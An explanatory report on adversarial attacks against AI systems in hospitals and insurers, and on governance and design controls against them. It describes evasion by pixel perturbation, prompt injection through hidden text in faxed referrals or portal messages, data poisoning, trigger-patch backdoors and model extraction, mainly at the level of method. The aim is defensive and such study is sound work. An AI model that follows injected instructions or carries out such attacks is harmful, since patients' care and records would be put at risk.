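# Adversarial attacks on AI systems in healthcare organisations, and what early governance can do about them

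## How healthcare organisations use AI and how it can be attacked

Hospitals, clinics and health insurers use artificial intelligence (AI) to read medical images, estimate which patients are likely to get worse, write notes and handle bills. An enterprise AI system is one that an organisation uses in its own working processes, whether it bought the system, built it or switched it on inside software it already had. The system's model is the mathematical function it learned from examples. An adversarial attack is an attempt to make an AI system behave wrongly by manipulating its inputs, its training data or the model itself.

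Research on such attacks predates most of the AI products now used on hospital wards. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which dates the earliest known work to 1988 and the first demonstrations against spam filters to 2004. By 2013 two research groups had independently found an effective way to fool neural networks, the kind of model used for most image recognition today.

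### Four kinds of system

An image reader takes a scan and returns a finding. A typical one examines CT scans of the head for signs of bleeding. When it detects them, it moves the scan to the top of the queue for the radiologist, who still writes the report.

Risk scores use data from the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's central database of diagnoses, test results, medicines and notes. A sepsis score, for instance, estimates the chance that an inpatient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts a nurse when the estimate passes a threshold. Image readers and risk scores are both predictive AI, which puts a case into a category or gives it a number.

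Large language models are a type of generative AI that produces new text. In hospitals, they turn a recorded consultation into a draft note (ambient documentation), condense a long chart into a page, or answer patients. HIT Consultant (2026) describes drafting assistants inside the EHR that write a first reply to a patient's message for a clinician to review. A chatbot that answers patients directly does much the same job without a clinician reviewing its replies.

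An agent is an AI system that takes actions through other software. A summarising tool would show a clerk that a referral looks urgent, whereas an agent would open the patient's record, find a free appointment, book it and message the patient. An agent is usually built on a language model running in a loop. The model proposes a step, other software carries it out and feeds the result back to the model, and this repeats until the task is done.

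### How widely organisations use them

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) found that 71% of US hospitals had predictive AI built into their EHR in 2024, up from 66% the year before. About nine in ten of those hospitals used it to predict inpatients' risks or the course of their illness. Administrative uses grew faster, and the share using it for billing rose from 36% to 61% in one year. Predictive AI was much more common in hospitals that belonged to a multi-hospital system (86%) than in independent ones (37%). About half of the surveyed hospitals responded, and the researchers weighted the answers to correct for this.

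Hospitals began using generative AI later, and its use has grown quickly. In *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) report that 31.5% of 2,174 hospitals used it in 2024 and another 24.7% planned to start within a year. A newer study gives its main result in its title, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*.

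The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which ran in January and February, found that 72% of doctors used at least one AI tool. The survey's headline figure of 81% also includes the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The share of doctors using AI to summarise charts rose from 12% in 2024 to 28% in 2026, and the share using it to draft replies to patients' messages rose from 9% to 19%. In 2026, 17% used it for assistive diagnosis, the category closest to image reading.

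Surveys of whole organisations tend to report higher adoption, but their figures are less informative because one tool in one department can be enough to count as an adopter. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI*, 75% of 120 US health systems use at least one AI application, up from 59% in 2025. Becker's Hospital Review's *Where healthcare is really using AI in 2025* gives 79% for ambient documentation alone. A Deloitte survey cited by HIT Consultant measured scale and found that about 30% of health systems ran generative AI at scale in selected areas and 2% across the whole enterprise. None of these figures counts agents separately.

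Many healthcare organisations use AI, but their use of it is still fairly limited. Wide adoption probably matters more to attackers than heavy use, because a single tool that reads text from outside the organisation gives them a way in.

### One patient's data, and who can touch it

For example, a family doctor might hear something odd in a patient's chest and refer her to a hospital by fax. At the hospital, software turns the fax into text, a language model extracts the reason for the referral, and an agent opens her record and books a scan. The fax number accepts pages from anyone who dials it, so an outsider could send text to both the model and the agent without access to the hospital's network. Someone at the referring practice could do the same, and their fax would look like an ordinary referral.

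The scan is harder to reach because it travels from the scanner to an image archive and then to the image reader, all inside the hospital's network. An outsider has to break in before altering it, but an employee with rights to the archive or a supplier's engineer who services the equipment remotely already has access. Scans that arrive on a disc from another clinic are vulnerable because the clinic, and often the patient, has had possession of the file.

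Suppose the hospital admits her. Throughout her stay, an AI system calculates a risk score from the vital signs, diagnoses and medicines that staff record. She supplies some of the information herself, in questionnaires and in conversation with the nurse. Patients distorted their answers to get a drug or an earlier bed long before hospitals had AI, but a patient who knows roughly what raises the score can do this more precisely. An employee can change the entries directly.

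After discharge, the patient writes to the hospital through its online patient portal. The person using her login, who may be a thief, controls the full text of the message, and the AI assistant that drafts the reply processes all of it. A nurse sees the draft before it goes out.

Finally, the hospital's billing software proposes codes for her treatment to go on the insurance claim, and the insurer's software may check them. HIT Consultant reports a survey in which 37% of health systems used generative AI somewhere in billing and collection, and 45% used AI to work on claims that insurers had denied. The provider or its billing contractor can have a motive to attack the insurer's model, since a claim written to tip the model towards approval is worth money.

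Each of these steps depends on a supplier, which trains the model and sends updates that the hospital installs largely on trust. An intruder or a dishonest employee at the supplier could reach many customers at once. Chang and colleagues found that 80% of hospitals with predictive AI got at least some of it from their EHR vendor, so supply is considerably concentrated. The hospital's records may also be used for further training, and a false entry can then affect a later model even if it misleads nobody when it is made.

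### The attacks

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by what the attacker wants: to put the system out of service, to make it produce an output the attacker has chosen, to extract private information or, with generative AI, to get round restrictions on misuse. They also sort attacks by whether they happen during training or after an organisation has deployed the model.

**Evasion** belongs to the period after deployment. The attacker alters an input, often so slightly that a person sees no difference, and the trained model misjudges it. The altered input is an adversarial example. In the classic formulation, *x* is the scan, *f* the model, *t* the wrong answer that the attacker wants and *δ* the change to the pixels. The attacker then looks for the smallest change that works:

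minimise ‖*δ*‖₂ subject to *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *t*

The term ‖*δ*‖₂ measures the size of the change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. An attacker with access to the model's internals can compute which direction to change each pixel to push the output towards *t*. A scan has so many pixels that changes too small to see can add up to a large shift in the output. Researchers are still studying why models are so sensitive. One explanation Vassilev and colleagues mention is that models rely on image features that predict the right label but do not match what people perceive.

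The same idea applies to risk scores and text, but with more constraints. A patient record may hold a few dozen relevant values, compared with a million pixels in an image, and each value must stay medically plausible because an impossible potassium level, for example, will attract attention. In text, an attacker cannot change a word by a tiny fraction and has to swap or misspell words while preserving the meaning.

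**Prompt injection** is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because the model receives the developer's instructions, a nurse's request and the contents of a faxed letter as a single run of text, and nothing in that format reliably marks the letter as material to read rather than instructions to follow. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database executes commands typed into an ordinary form field.

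A prompt injection is direct when the system's user types it, as when a patient manipulates a chatbot she is talking to. It is indirect when the attacker hides it in material that the model reads on someone else's behalf. The same portal message from a patient can be a direct injection if a chatbot answers her, because she is the user, or an indirect one if the hospital's drafting assistant prepares a reply for a nurse, because the nurse is then the user. The difference matters because the user in an indirect injection is often the victim and has no reason to suspect an attack. The risk is greater with an agent, because the attacker's instruction may make it take actions, such as opening a record or sending a message, as well as write bad text.

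**Data poisoning** corrupts the data that a model learns from so that the model misbehaves. A crude attack degrades the model for everyone, and ordinary performance checks usually catch it. A targeted attack changes the output for only a few chosen cases and leaves average accuracy almost unchanged. The attacker may give training examples false labels, or may keep the labels correct and alter only the examples, which is harder to spot. In federated learning, several hospitals train a shared model by each sending updates to it instead of pooling their records, and one compromised participant can send malicious updates.

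A **backdoor** is a planted fault that makes a model go wrong only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In a design researchers published in 2017, the attacker adds a small patch to some of the training images and labels them all with the wrong answer they want the model to give. The model learns to connect the patch with that answer. It performs normally on images without the patch, so it passes validation, but anyone who can add the patch to an image can later trigger the error. This attack requires access to the training data and, afterwards, to the input. A supplier, or someone who has broken into one, can avoid the need for access to the training data by delivering a model that already contains the backdoor. Researchers have shown that such backdoors can survive further training by the customer.

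Vassilev and colleagues say poisoning attacks are difficult to carry out in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training. The documented cases they list hit a Microsoft chatbot, Google's spam filter and a malware-scanning service, all of which kept learning from whatever the public sent them. A hospital model that stays fixed between updates gives outsiders far less opportunity than those systems did, though a supplier or an employee who edits records has more opportunity than an outsider.

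### What the attacker knows

A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the model's internals. Few people who want to harm a hospital will have that knowledge, but researchers study these attacks to see how a system holds up against the strongest possible attacker. In a black-box attack, the attacker only sends inputs and sees outputs. Vassilev and colleagues regard this as the most practical kind because it needs only the interface that ordinary users have, and they report that recent methods of black-box evasion typically need fewer than a thousand queries. A thousand queries is a lot for a patient with one portal account, but someone with a licence for the same commercial product at another clinic could send that many in an afternoon.

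Many cases fall in between. The attacker may know the type of model but not its parameters, or may hold data similar to the data it learned from. An attacker without white-box access can also use white-box methods by training a substitute model on the same task, building the attack against it, and trying the result on the real target. This often works, apparently because models with the same task learn similar boundaries between categories. Keeping a model secret therefore gives a hospital some protection, but less than it might expect.

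Real attackers may use simpler methods than white-box optimisation. Vassilev and colleagues cite an examination of a commercial detector of phishing websites. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, which the attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without using optimisation. White-box results from a laboratory are evidence of what is possible, but much weaker evidence of what a hospital will see.

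Some attacks steal the model or information about its training data without changing what the system does, so they belong under privacy protection rather than the manipulation of medical AI. In model extraction, an attacker queries the model and uses its answers to reconstruct its design and parameters or, more realistically, to build a copy that performs about as well. Extraction can still aid manipulation, because an attacker with a good copy can take their time preparing attacks on the original. Membership inference establishes whether a particular person's record was in the training data, which for a study of a rare disease amounts to disclosing a diagnosis. Other methods recover the contents of training records.

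### Attack, error, drift and ransomware

When a sepsis score stays low while a patient is developing sepsis, the nurse's screen looks the same whether the cause is error, bias, drift or an attack. It may be a plain error, since no model catches every case. If the score misses patients of one group more often than others, perhaps because few of them appeared in the training data, the problem is bias. Drift is a change in data or performance compared with what the model was validated on, and it need not have a hostile cause. For example, the laboratory may replace an analyser, making every result slightly different. If somebody altered an entry to keep the score low, it is an attack.

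An attack differs from an ordinary error because a person chose the failure. The attacker looks for inputs on which the model is wrong and, after a repair, can look again. High average accuracy is therefore weak evidence of safety against manipulation. A model could be right for 95% of ordinary patients and wrong on nearly every case that an attacker had prepared. Chang and colleagues found that in 2024, among hospitals with predictive AI, 82% evaluated models for accuracy, 74% evaluated them for bias, and 79% evaluated or monitored them after deployment. These checks address error, bias and drift but do not test for attacks, though they might detect one by luck or through its side effects.

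Ransomware is a different kind of attack, in which criminals break into a network, encrypt its data, often copy it as well, and demand payment. It may take down AI systems along with everything else, but it works just as well on a hospital with no AI, and the NIST taxonomy excludes conventional hacking of this sort. Conventional hacking can still lead to an adversarial attack if the intruder uses the access to change scans or training data. Ordinary network security therefore already prevents some adversarial attacks.

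AI governance is the set of roles, rules, reviews and records through which an organisation decides which AI to use and how to oversee it. It includes protection against attack, as in the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026), a voluntary guide from a coalition of American healthcare companies and providers.

People who accept all of this still disagree about what to do first. Some want healthcare organisations to set up governance early, before attacks become common. Others trust more in limiting what the systems can read and do, so that a model under an attacker's influence can do little harm. A third group wants the law to place the duty on the companies that make the systems. Sceptics think other risks, such as ransomware and everyday error, deserve more of a hospital's money and attention.

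## The case for early governance by healthcare organisations

Supporters of early governance want each hospital, clinic and insurer to act before attacks on AI systems become common, by deciding who is responsible for its systems, testing them against attack and monitoring them. They argue mainly that a hospital can set conditions fairly easily while it is still choosing an AI tool. A year later, it has signed the contract, connected the tool to its records and let staff reorganise their work around it, so even switching the tool off for a day may be difficult.

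### Who would gain from an attack

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, researchers in medicine, law and computing, had already fooled three accurate medical image classifiers when they wrote *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (*Science*, 2019). Much of the article is about who might want to carry out such attacks outside a laboratory.

Finlayson and colleagues thought the people most likely to attack healthcare AI were those who bill for care. American insurers process billions of claims a year, pay according to the codes on each claim, and increasingly use machine learning to look for fraud. Finlayson and colleagues put medical fraud at $250 billion and described upcoding, in which a provider bills for a more expensive service than the one it gave, as rampant. A billing team could use adversarial methods to search automatically for the combination of codes that pays most or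 that the insurer is least likely to reject.

Some of this behaviour falls short of fraud. The Endocrine Society, a professional body for hormone specialists, advised doctors on its website not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers would probably refuse the claim. It suggested billing for the conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure. Every code on the resulting claim is accurate, but the doctor has chosen the input to get the output she wants. Software could do the same across thousands of claims.

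Finlayson and colleagues expected insurers and fraudsters to adapt to each other. Suppose an insurer pays to remove a mole only if its classifier rates a photograph of the mole as suspicious. Fraudsters might begin by sending photographs of other patients' moles. If the insurer learned to catch that, the fraudsters could make an imperceptible change to the right patient's photograph. They might also turn the camera, since rotating an image to a particular angle can fool such models and a dermatologist may hold a camera at any angle.

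Other motives are more sympathetic. A doctor who is certain that a patient needs an opioid might add phrases to the record to get past an insurer's risk score. A company running a drug trial might alter the images taken after treatment if a regulator allowed an algorithm to judge the results. These cases were hypothetical, and according to the article, nobody had yet found a cutting-edge adversarial attack in health care, so there was much better evidence of a motive than of attacks.

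### Acting now or waiting

Finlayson and colleagues weighed the case for acting early against the "procrastination principle", an idea from the design of the early internet. Its engineers kept the network simple and left many problems for users to solve when they arose, which made the network easier to extend. Early action on medical AI might produce more resilient systems, but it might also commit hospitals to wrong guesses about the threat and to rules that hold back useful tools.

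The article rejects the strictest form of early action, which would keep vulnerable models out of use until they were secure. The general defences of the time made models less accurate, and a defender has to stop every attack because a single success is enough for an attacker. Waiting for secure models could have long delayed tools that would have helped patients.

Finlayson and colleagues preferred smaller steps, such as computing a "fingerprint", or hash, of a scan or test result at the moment of capture and storing it securely. A hash is a short string calculated from the whole file, and changing even one pixel produces a different string. An investigator can later compare the stored hash with that of the file the model received. The researchers suggested extending the federal rules for clinical laboratories to require such practices.

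A fingerprint would reveal that a scan had been altered in the archive. It would not detect manipulation by turning the camera or carefully choosing billing codes, because that happens before there is a file to fingerprint.

Later developments partly support the case for waiting. The article discusses altered pixels, swapped synonyms and selected codes, but not prompt injection, which is now a main concern of hospital guidance. Detailed rules written in 2019 would have missed it. Supporters of early governance can reply that much of what they want does not depend on predicting the type of attack. A list of AI systems, a named owner, good logs and a practised way of switching a tool off would help against prompt injection as well as the attacks the article describes.

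Some of these things are also hard to create later. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) warns that many organisations discover only when they draw up an inventory that AI has arrived without review. It may have come in a medical device's firmware update or as a new feature of the record system, and the organisation then has to assess a product it already depends on. Logs that investigators need cannot be created afterwards, and monitoring works poorly without a record of how the system normally behaves.

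The Health Sector Coordinating Council's governance guide also describes "skill atrophy", in which staff who rely on a tool for long enough lose the ability to do the work themselves. The manual fallback then gets worse every year that the hospital puts off testing it. These are good reasons to start early, though the council supports them only with reasoning and gives no figures for how often such problems occur.

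### The council's two guides

The council's cybersecurity working group has almost 500 member organisations, including hospitals, insurers, drug companies and device makers. According to its *Artificial Intelligence 2026 Guidance Previews* (2025), it formed a task group on AI security in October 2024 with 115 healthcare organisations. The group's supplier guide came out on 15 April 2026. The council released the group's governance guide, dated May, on 1 June. The accompanying announcement, *Health Sector Publishes Framework A.I. Cybersecurity Governance* (2026), lists data poisoning, drift and adversarial attacks as the risks the guide addresses.

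In *Health Sector Publishes Guide for Third-Party A.I. Cybersecurity* (2026), the council explained that a separate supplier guide was needed because many healthcare organisations have incomplete lists of their suppliers, and suppliers do not report some AI-specific security risks. If a hospital does not ask about these risks, its suppliers may never raise them.

Both guides are voluntary. The governance guide often uses "must" to mark a baseline requirement, but these requirements bind an organisation only if it adopts them as internal rules.

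Three people, from Censinet, Google and the hospital system McLaren Health, led work on the governance guide. Other contributors came from the device makers BD and Philips, the mental health company Headspace, Columbia Memorial Hospital, a consultancy, and CHIME, an association of health information executives. Censinet and McLaren also led the supplier guide, with contributors from insurers, more device makers and security firms such as Fortified Health Security. Google and Philips sell AI to hospitals. Censinet sells software for managing supplier risk, so it could gain if hospitals assessed their suppliers more often. The contributors know the products well and their advice may be sound, but their interests are a reason to want independent evidence that it works.

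Neither of the council's guides reports a measured reduction in attacks or compares organisations that follow the advice with those that do not. Both guides are only a few months old, so there has been little time to measure their effects. Finlayson and colleagues did not measure the effect of their proposed safeguards either.

The council had planned more than these two documents. The previews of November 2025 also list three playbooks on security operations, covering recovery from AI incidents, threat intelligence and the daily protection of AI systems. They list guidance for manufacturers on designing secure AI medical devices as well. The council meant to publish the whole series by the end of March 2026, but it missed that date for both the supplier guide and the governance guide.

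The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, issued joint guidance on AI in 2025. The Health Sector Coordinating Council expects the Joint Commission to develop accreditation requirements specific to AI and advises hospitals to design their governance with that in mind. Such requirements would give hospitals a much stronger reason to act than voluntary guidance does.

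### Buying a referral tool

Suppose a hospital with 300 beds wants a tool that summarises incoming referrals. The tool reads each faxed letter and writes a few lines with the reason for referral and a suggested urgency, which a clerk uses to book the appointment. The tool cannot book appointments itself, so the council's stricter rules for agents do not apply. At some point, somebody will fax a letter with hidden text that makes the model mark a routine case as urgent.

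The hospital first needs people with the authority to say yes or no. The council adjusts the structure to the number of beds:

- **Under 200 beds:** an existing quality or compliance committee takes on AI, with a part-time coordinator. The hospital may need a separate committee once it passes a threshold of its own choosing, such as five active AI systems or a single high-risk one.
- **200 to 500 beds:** a standing subcommittee reviews proposals, with at least clinical, security, privacy and legal members, and passes high-risk decisions upwards.
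- **Over 500 beds:** a dedicated committee has its own charter and reports to the board or to one of the board's committees.

The hospital in the example therefore sets up a subcommittee, which makes the head of outpatient booking the tool's owner. The council also recommends a rule for cases where clinicians want a tool and security staff object to it. Under this rule, an unresolved security risk that could endanger patients disqualifies the tool, whatever its clinical benefit. The committee may accept a lesser risk in writing if other protections are in place and there is a date for fixing the problem.

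Staff then enter the referral tool in the inventory, recording its supplier, its owner, the patient data it handles and the systems it connects to. They also interview heads of department to find AI that nobody has registered. They might learn that an update to the fax software has already switched on a built-in sorting feature. The sample policy in the council's supplier guide would keep such a feature off until the committee had reviewed it.

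The hospital then assigns a risk tier by scoring five things from 0 to 3. The referral tool might score as follows:

| What the hospital scores | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on patient safety | 2 | A wrong urgency could delay someone's care |
| Influence on clinical decisions | 2 | The summary shapes the booking |
| Autonomy | 1 | A clerk approves each result |
| Sensitivity of the data | 2 | The letters identify patients |
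| Risk of bias | 1 | The tool may handle some patients' letters worse |
| **Total** | **8** | Medium |

A total of 5 to 8 means medium risk, 9 to 12 high and 13 to 15 critical. Under the supplier guide, the whole system takes the highest tier that applies to any part of the workflow. The guide's example is a triage recommendation that changes where a patient is sent. The suggested urgency has a similar effect, so the hospital should treat the tool as high risk.

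That one step up makes a large difference to security because the governance guide reserves the full red-team exercise, independent penetration testing and the component list for high- and critical-risk systems. Both guides call for some prompt-injection testing of language models without limiting it to a tier. None of the five scores reflects how easily an outsider can get text into the system. A tool that reads faxes from strangers could get the same total as one that reads only the hospital's own notes, which seems a weakness in a method meant to guide protection against attack.

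Before signing a contract, the hospital sends questions to the supplier. The governance guide lists fifteen questions for any AI that handles patient data, including what logs the customer can see, how to reverse an update and whether staff can safely switch the system off. It adds six more for systems of medium risk and above, one of which covers defences against prompt injection and data poisoning. A hospital buying the referral tool would want to know how the product separates the text of a letter from the developer's instructions, and what happens when that separation fails.

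The contract should let the hospital postpone or reverse a significant update and require the supplier to help investigate incidents. It should also forbid the supplier from training on patient data without written permission. Hospitals usually want that term for privacy, but it also improves security by making a hostile letter less likely to end up in the training data of a later version.

If a security breach affects the hospital's data, the council wants the supplier to report it within 72 hours. For a compromised model or poisoned data, it asks for notice without unreasonable delay, and the 72-hour limit applies only where the law or the contract requires notice. A hospital whose contract doesn't require notice of these incidents may have no firm deadline to enforce. The supplier guide gives examples of shorter deadlines, with 24 to 48 hours for security incidents and 2 to 24 hours, depending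 on severity, in joint response plans. The buyer of the referral tool has good reason to ask for the shorter deadlines because the tool affects bookings every day.

The component list, also called an AI bill of materials, names the underlying model and its version, the software libraries, the hosting company and other subcontractors, and summarises where any extra training data came from. If researchers find a backdoor in a widely used model, the hospital can look up which of its tools contain that model without asking every supplier. A supplier may refuse, for commercial reasons, to describe its training data fully, and the hospital must then decide how much detail is enough.

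### Testing the tool before use

The hospital installs the tool in a test environment, away from live patient records. Technicians check the digital signature on the model to confirm that nobody altered it after the supplier released it. They also draw up a threat model, which lists the ways an attacker could reach the system and what each could achieve. The fax line is at the top of the list for the referral tool.

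Conventional code scanning is little help in detecting an AI system's weaknesses because, as the Health Sector Coordinating Council points out, these often lie in how the model behaves, and there may be no faulty line of code. To find these weaknesses, testers have to try attacks on the system and observe the results.

Red teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. The council recommends it in its governance guide for every high- and critical-risk system before deployment, after each material update and at least once a year. The testers look for ways to manipulate the output, get round safety restrictions, extract patient data or reach records the system should not open. To test the referral tool, they would fax invented letters containing hostile text and compare the summaries with those the tool produces when the hostile text is removed.

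The hospital can use its own staff for this testing, hire a security firm or require the supplier to provide an independent report. The council accepts that organisations with few resources will rely mostly on suppliers' reports, but it wants them to add targeted tests of their own connections. These local tests are important because a supplier's report may cover the model thoroughly but omit the hospital's fax line or the way its clerks use the summaries.

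The council also grades an organisation's governance from 1 to 5 and wants at least level 4 before the organisation deploys a high-risk system. At that level, AI review is part of ordinary purchasing and change control, and managers regularly measure how well it works. Few organisations starting from nothing could reach level 4 quickly, and smaller hospitals may lack the staff to reach it at all.

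Before launch, the clerks practise working a morning without the tool, reading the letters and judging urgency as they used to. The council wants hospitals to repeat this kind of exercise at least once a year. The tool then starts in one department under closer supervision, and the hospital keeps the option of returning to the previous arrangement.

### Running it

Once the tool is in use, runtime guardrails check the model's input and output. A filter looks for input text that resembles instructions or is unusually long, and the software separates the letter from the developer's instructions as well as it can. For the output, the software might accept only one of three urgency levels and a summary of limited length. This would stop an attacker from making the tool write an arbitrary message to the clerk, but it would not stop the model from choosing the wrong urgency level.

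The software logs each letter, the summary, the clerk's decision and the version of the model. Where the output informed a clinical decision, the council wants the hospital to keep these logs for as long as it keeps the medical record. It also recommends keeping a copy of every version the hospital has used, including its settings, so that investigators can reproduce what the tool did on a given day. With most bought products, only the supplier can keep one, so the hospital would need to require this in the contract.

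Monitoring compares the tool's performance with its pre-launch test results. Staff might track the share of referrals the tool marks as urgent and how often clerks overrule it. A single hostile letter would barely change either figure. A clerk who reads the letter and notices that the tool has marked a mild complaint as urgent has a better chance of catching the attack. The council therefore wants staff to have a simple way to report suspicious output, separate from the ordinary IT helpdesk.

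According to the supplier guide, updates can reset security settings to their defaults, so the hospital checks the settings and repeats its main tests after each one. If the supplier has retrained the model, the red team tests it again. For a high-risk supplier, the council also recommends a performance review twice a year and a full reassessment every year.

The board receives a quarterly report covering the number of AI systems in each risk tier, incidents and near misses, overdue security fixes, and unregistered tools that staff have discovered. If many hospitals kept these figures in the same form and shared them, the data could eventually show whether governance reduces successful attacks. The council does not propose such a study in either guide.

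### When a hostile letter gets through

When a clerk reports that the tool has marked a routine knee complaint as urgent, and a technician finds hidden text in the fax, the hospital already has a plan to follow. The council divides AI incidents into six categories, including deliberate manipulation of a model, and recommends a rehearsal with clinical staff at least once a year.

The supplier guide describes a response in stages, first limiting how much the system processes, then restricting its inputs or outputs, then removing some of its functions and finally shutting it down. The hospital in the example might first hold back faxes from numbers it does not recognise. It could then remove the suggested urgency but keep the summaries. If that was not enough, the clerks would go back to reading every letter.

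Before anyone repairs the tool, technicians save the model, its settings and the logs as evidence. The response team then works out when the attack began, which patients it affected and which decisions relied on the false output. The team also searches the logs for earlier letters with similar text. A clinician reviews the patients who were waiting at the time, because a false urgent case may have taken an appointment from a real one. The hospital tells the supplier, whose other customers may have received similar letters.

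The tool may return to service when the hospital has met five conditions:

1. Staff have found the root cause and fixed it.
2. The model has passed its original tests again, along with tests on data from the period of the incident.
3. Clinicians have checked whether any patient needs follow-up.
4. The committee has reconsidered the risk tier.
5. The hospital has recorded what happened and what it learned.

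The first condition is hard to meet for prompt injection, because the root cause is how language models read text, which a hospital cannot change. The hospital has more control over how malicious text reaches the model. It could accept automated referrals only from practices it had verified and send all other faxes straight to a clerk. That would block the easiest route, although a dishonest person at a verified practice could still send malicious text in a referral.

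### Which attack each control addresses

The Health Sector Coordinating Council matches some of its controls to particular attacks, and the other pairings in the table below are based on how the attacks work. The table shows what each control is meant to do, but not how well it works.

| Control | Attack | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Any attack on a system that nobody has reviewed | Prevent, by finding exposed systems; contain, by showing where a compromised product is in use |
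| Risk tier | All | Decide how many of the other controls a system gets |
| Supplier questions and contract terms | Data poisoning, backdoors, prompt injection | Prevent, by ruling out weak products; contain, through prompt notice |
| Component list | Backdoor or poisoning in a shared model | Contain |
| Digital signature on the model | Tampering between supplier and hospital | Detect |
| Fingerprint at capture, as Finlayson and colleagues proposed | Evasion by altering a stored scan or result | Detect |
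| Red teaming | Evasion, prompt injection, extraction of data | Prevent, by finding weaknesses first |
| Input filters and separation of instructions from data | Prompt injection | Prevent |
| Fixed output formats and human review | Prompt injection, evasion | Detect and contain |
| Limits and alerts on queries | Model extraction, black-box evasion | Prevent and detect |
| Logs | All | Detect, and show how far an attack reached |
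| Performance monitoring and staff reports | Data poisoning, prompt injection | Detect |
| Off switch and manual fallback | All | Contain |
| Retesting before return to service | Data poisoning, tampering | Prevent a repeat |

Backdoors are the hardest of these attacks for a hospital to deal with. A valid signature proves that the model came from the supplier, but the supplier may have shipped the backdoor without knowing it. Validation and monitoring will probably miss it too. The hospital therefore depends on the supplier's care and, once someone discovers the backdoor, on quick notice and an accurate component list.

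The controls mostly protect an organisation from outsiders, careless suppliers and disloyal staff, but Finlayson and colleagues worried most that billing teams might manipulate an insurer's model to benefit their employer. A hospital's AI committee has little financial reason to look for such manipulation. However, the council recommends including finance leaders on the committee when AI handles billing, and warns that false claims can make the hospital liable.

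The insurer has a strong reason to look for tampering, but it sees only the finished claim. A digital fingerprint taken at capture would help it check a photograph or scan, but the provider under suspicion would take the fingerprint. Voluntary governance is weak here, which may be why Finlayson and colleagues wanted to add their safeguard to the rules laboratories already have to follow.

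## The case for limiting what AI systems can read and do

A hospital can block the sender of a faxed referral that contains hidden text, but it cannot make a language model reliably separate instructions from the material it reads. Some security specialists therefore advise organisations to assume that some injections will succeed and to limit in advance the damage they could do. A hospital can do this by restricting which records an AI system can open and which actions it can take, and by requiring a person's approval for some of those actions.

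### Why filtering works for databases but not for language models

Vassilev and colleagues, among others, compare prompt injection to SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls the comparison dangerous because SQL injection has a complete solution, while prompt injection may never have one.

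Suppose a receptionist looks up a patient by surname. A badly written program pastes whatever she types into a database command, so anyone who types part of a command instead of a name can make the database run it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the database a command with a gap for the surname and sends the surname separately. The database can then only search for what was typed, not run it as a command.

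A language model has no such gap because it only predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) from all the text so far. Developers can put markers around the letter or train the model to give priority to instructions outside it, and David C accepts that such techniques make injection harder. But the markers are just more tokens, and nothing forces the model to respond to them as it was trained to every time.

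Blocking known phrases works even less well, because an attacker can always reword an instruction. Medical letters are also hard to filter because many of them consist largely of instructions. A cardiologist may ask a colleague to stop one drug, start another and repeat a blood test in two weeks. A filter that removed everything resembling an instruction would remove these requests too.

David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that has more rights than an attacker and uses them on the attacker's behalf. For example, someone who sends a fax to a hospital cannot change its prescriptions, but the AI assistant that reads the fax might be able to. David C doubts that programmers can fix this problem in language models as they can in ordinary programs, and says that a language model may be the wrong tool for a job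 where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

Six government cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US were similarly cautious about agents in *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, published in May 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), one of the six, advises organisations to introduce agents gradually and limit them to low-risk tasks. According to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*, the agencies would ideally also limit agents to non-sensitive work. Taken literally, that would exclude most uses in a hospital, where even an appointment can reveal a diagnosis.

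Limits on what AI systems can read and do may still be necessary even as models get better at resisting attacks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 injection tests on each of five models without any added protection. The attacks succeeded 36% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against the newer Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that the GPT-5.5 result may reflect the particular attacks in the test. Attackers have defeated published defences before by adapting to them.

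### The council's six principles for agents

The Health Sector Coordinating Council devotes part of its governance guide to agents, because a compromised agent can take a series of harmful actions before anyone notices. It sets out six principles:

1. An agent gets only the tools, data and actions that its purpose requires, and technical controls enforce those limits.
2. A person authorises consequential actions before the agent carries them out.
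3. The system logs every action, including the data involved, what triggered it and who authorised the agent's operation.
4. Staff can stop an agent partway through a series of actions, hold the remaining ones for review and preserve evidence. They test this at least once a year.
5. Where several agents work together, the organisation governs their combined behaviour, so that an agent with little access cannot use another to get more.
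6. An agent cannot change its own instructions, tools or permissions.

The first principle is known in computer security as least privilege. In the council's example, an agent that drafts clinical notes should have no credentials for submitting orders or changing medication lists. The same reasoning applies to what an agent can read. An agent that books scans needs access to the scanner's free times, but not to the comments staff type into the calendar, where an attacker could hide an instruction.

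David C passes on a rule from an online discussion between two software developers: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A stranger who faxes a letter has no right to open a patient's record or order a drug, so under this rule an assistant would have no right to do either while working from that letter.

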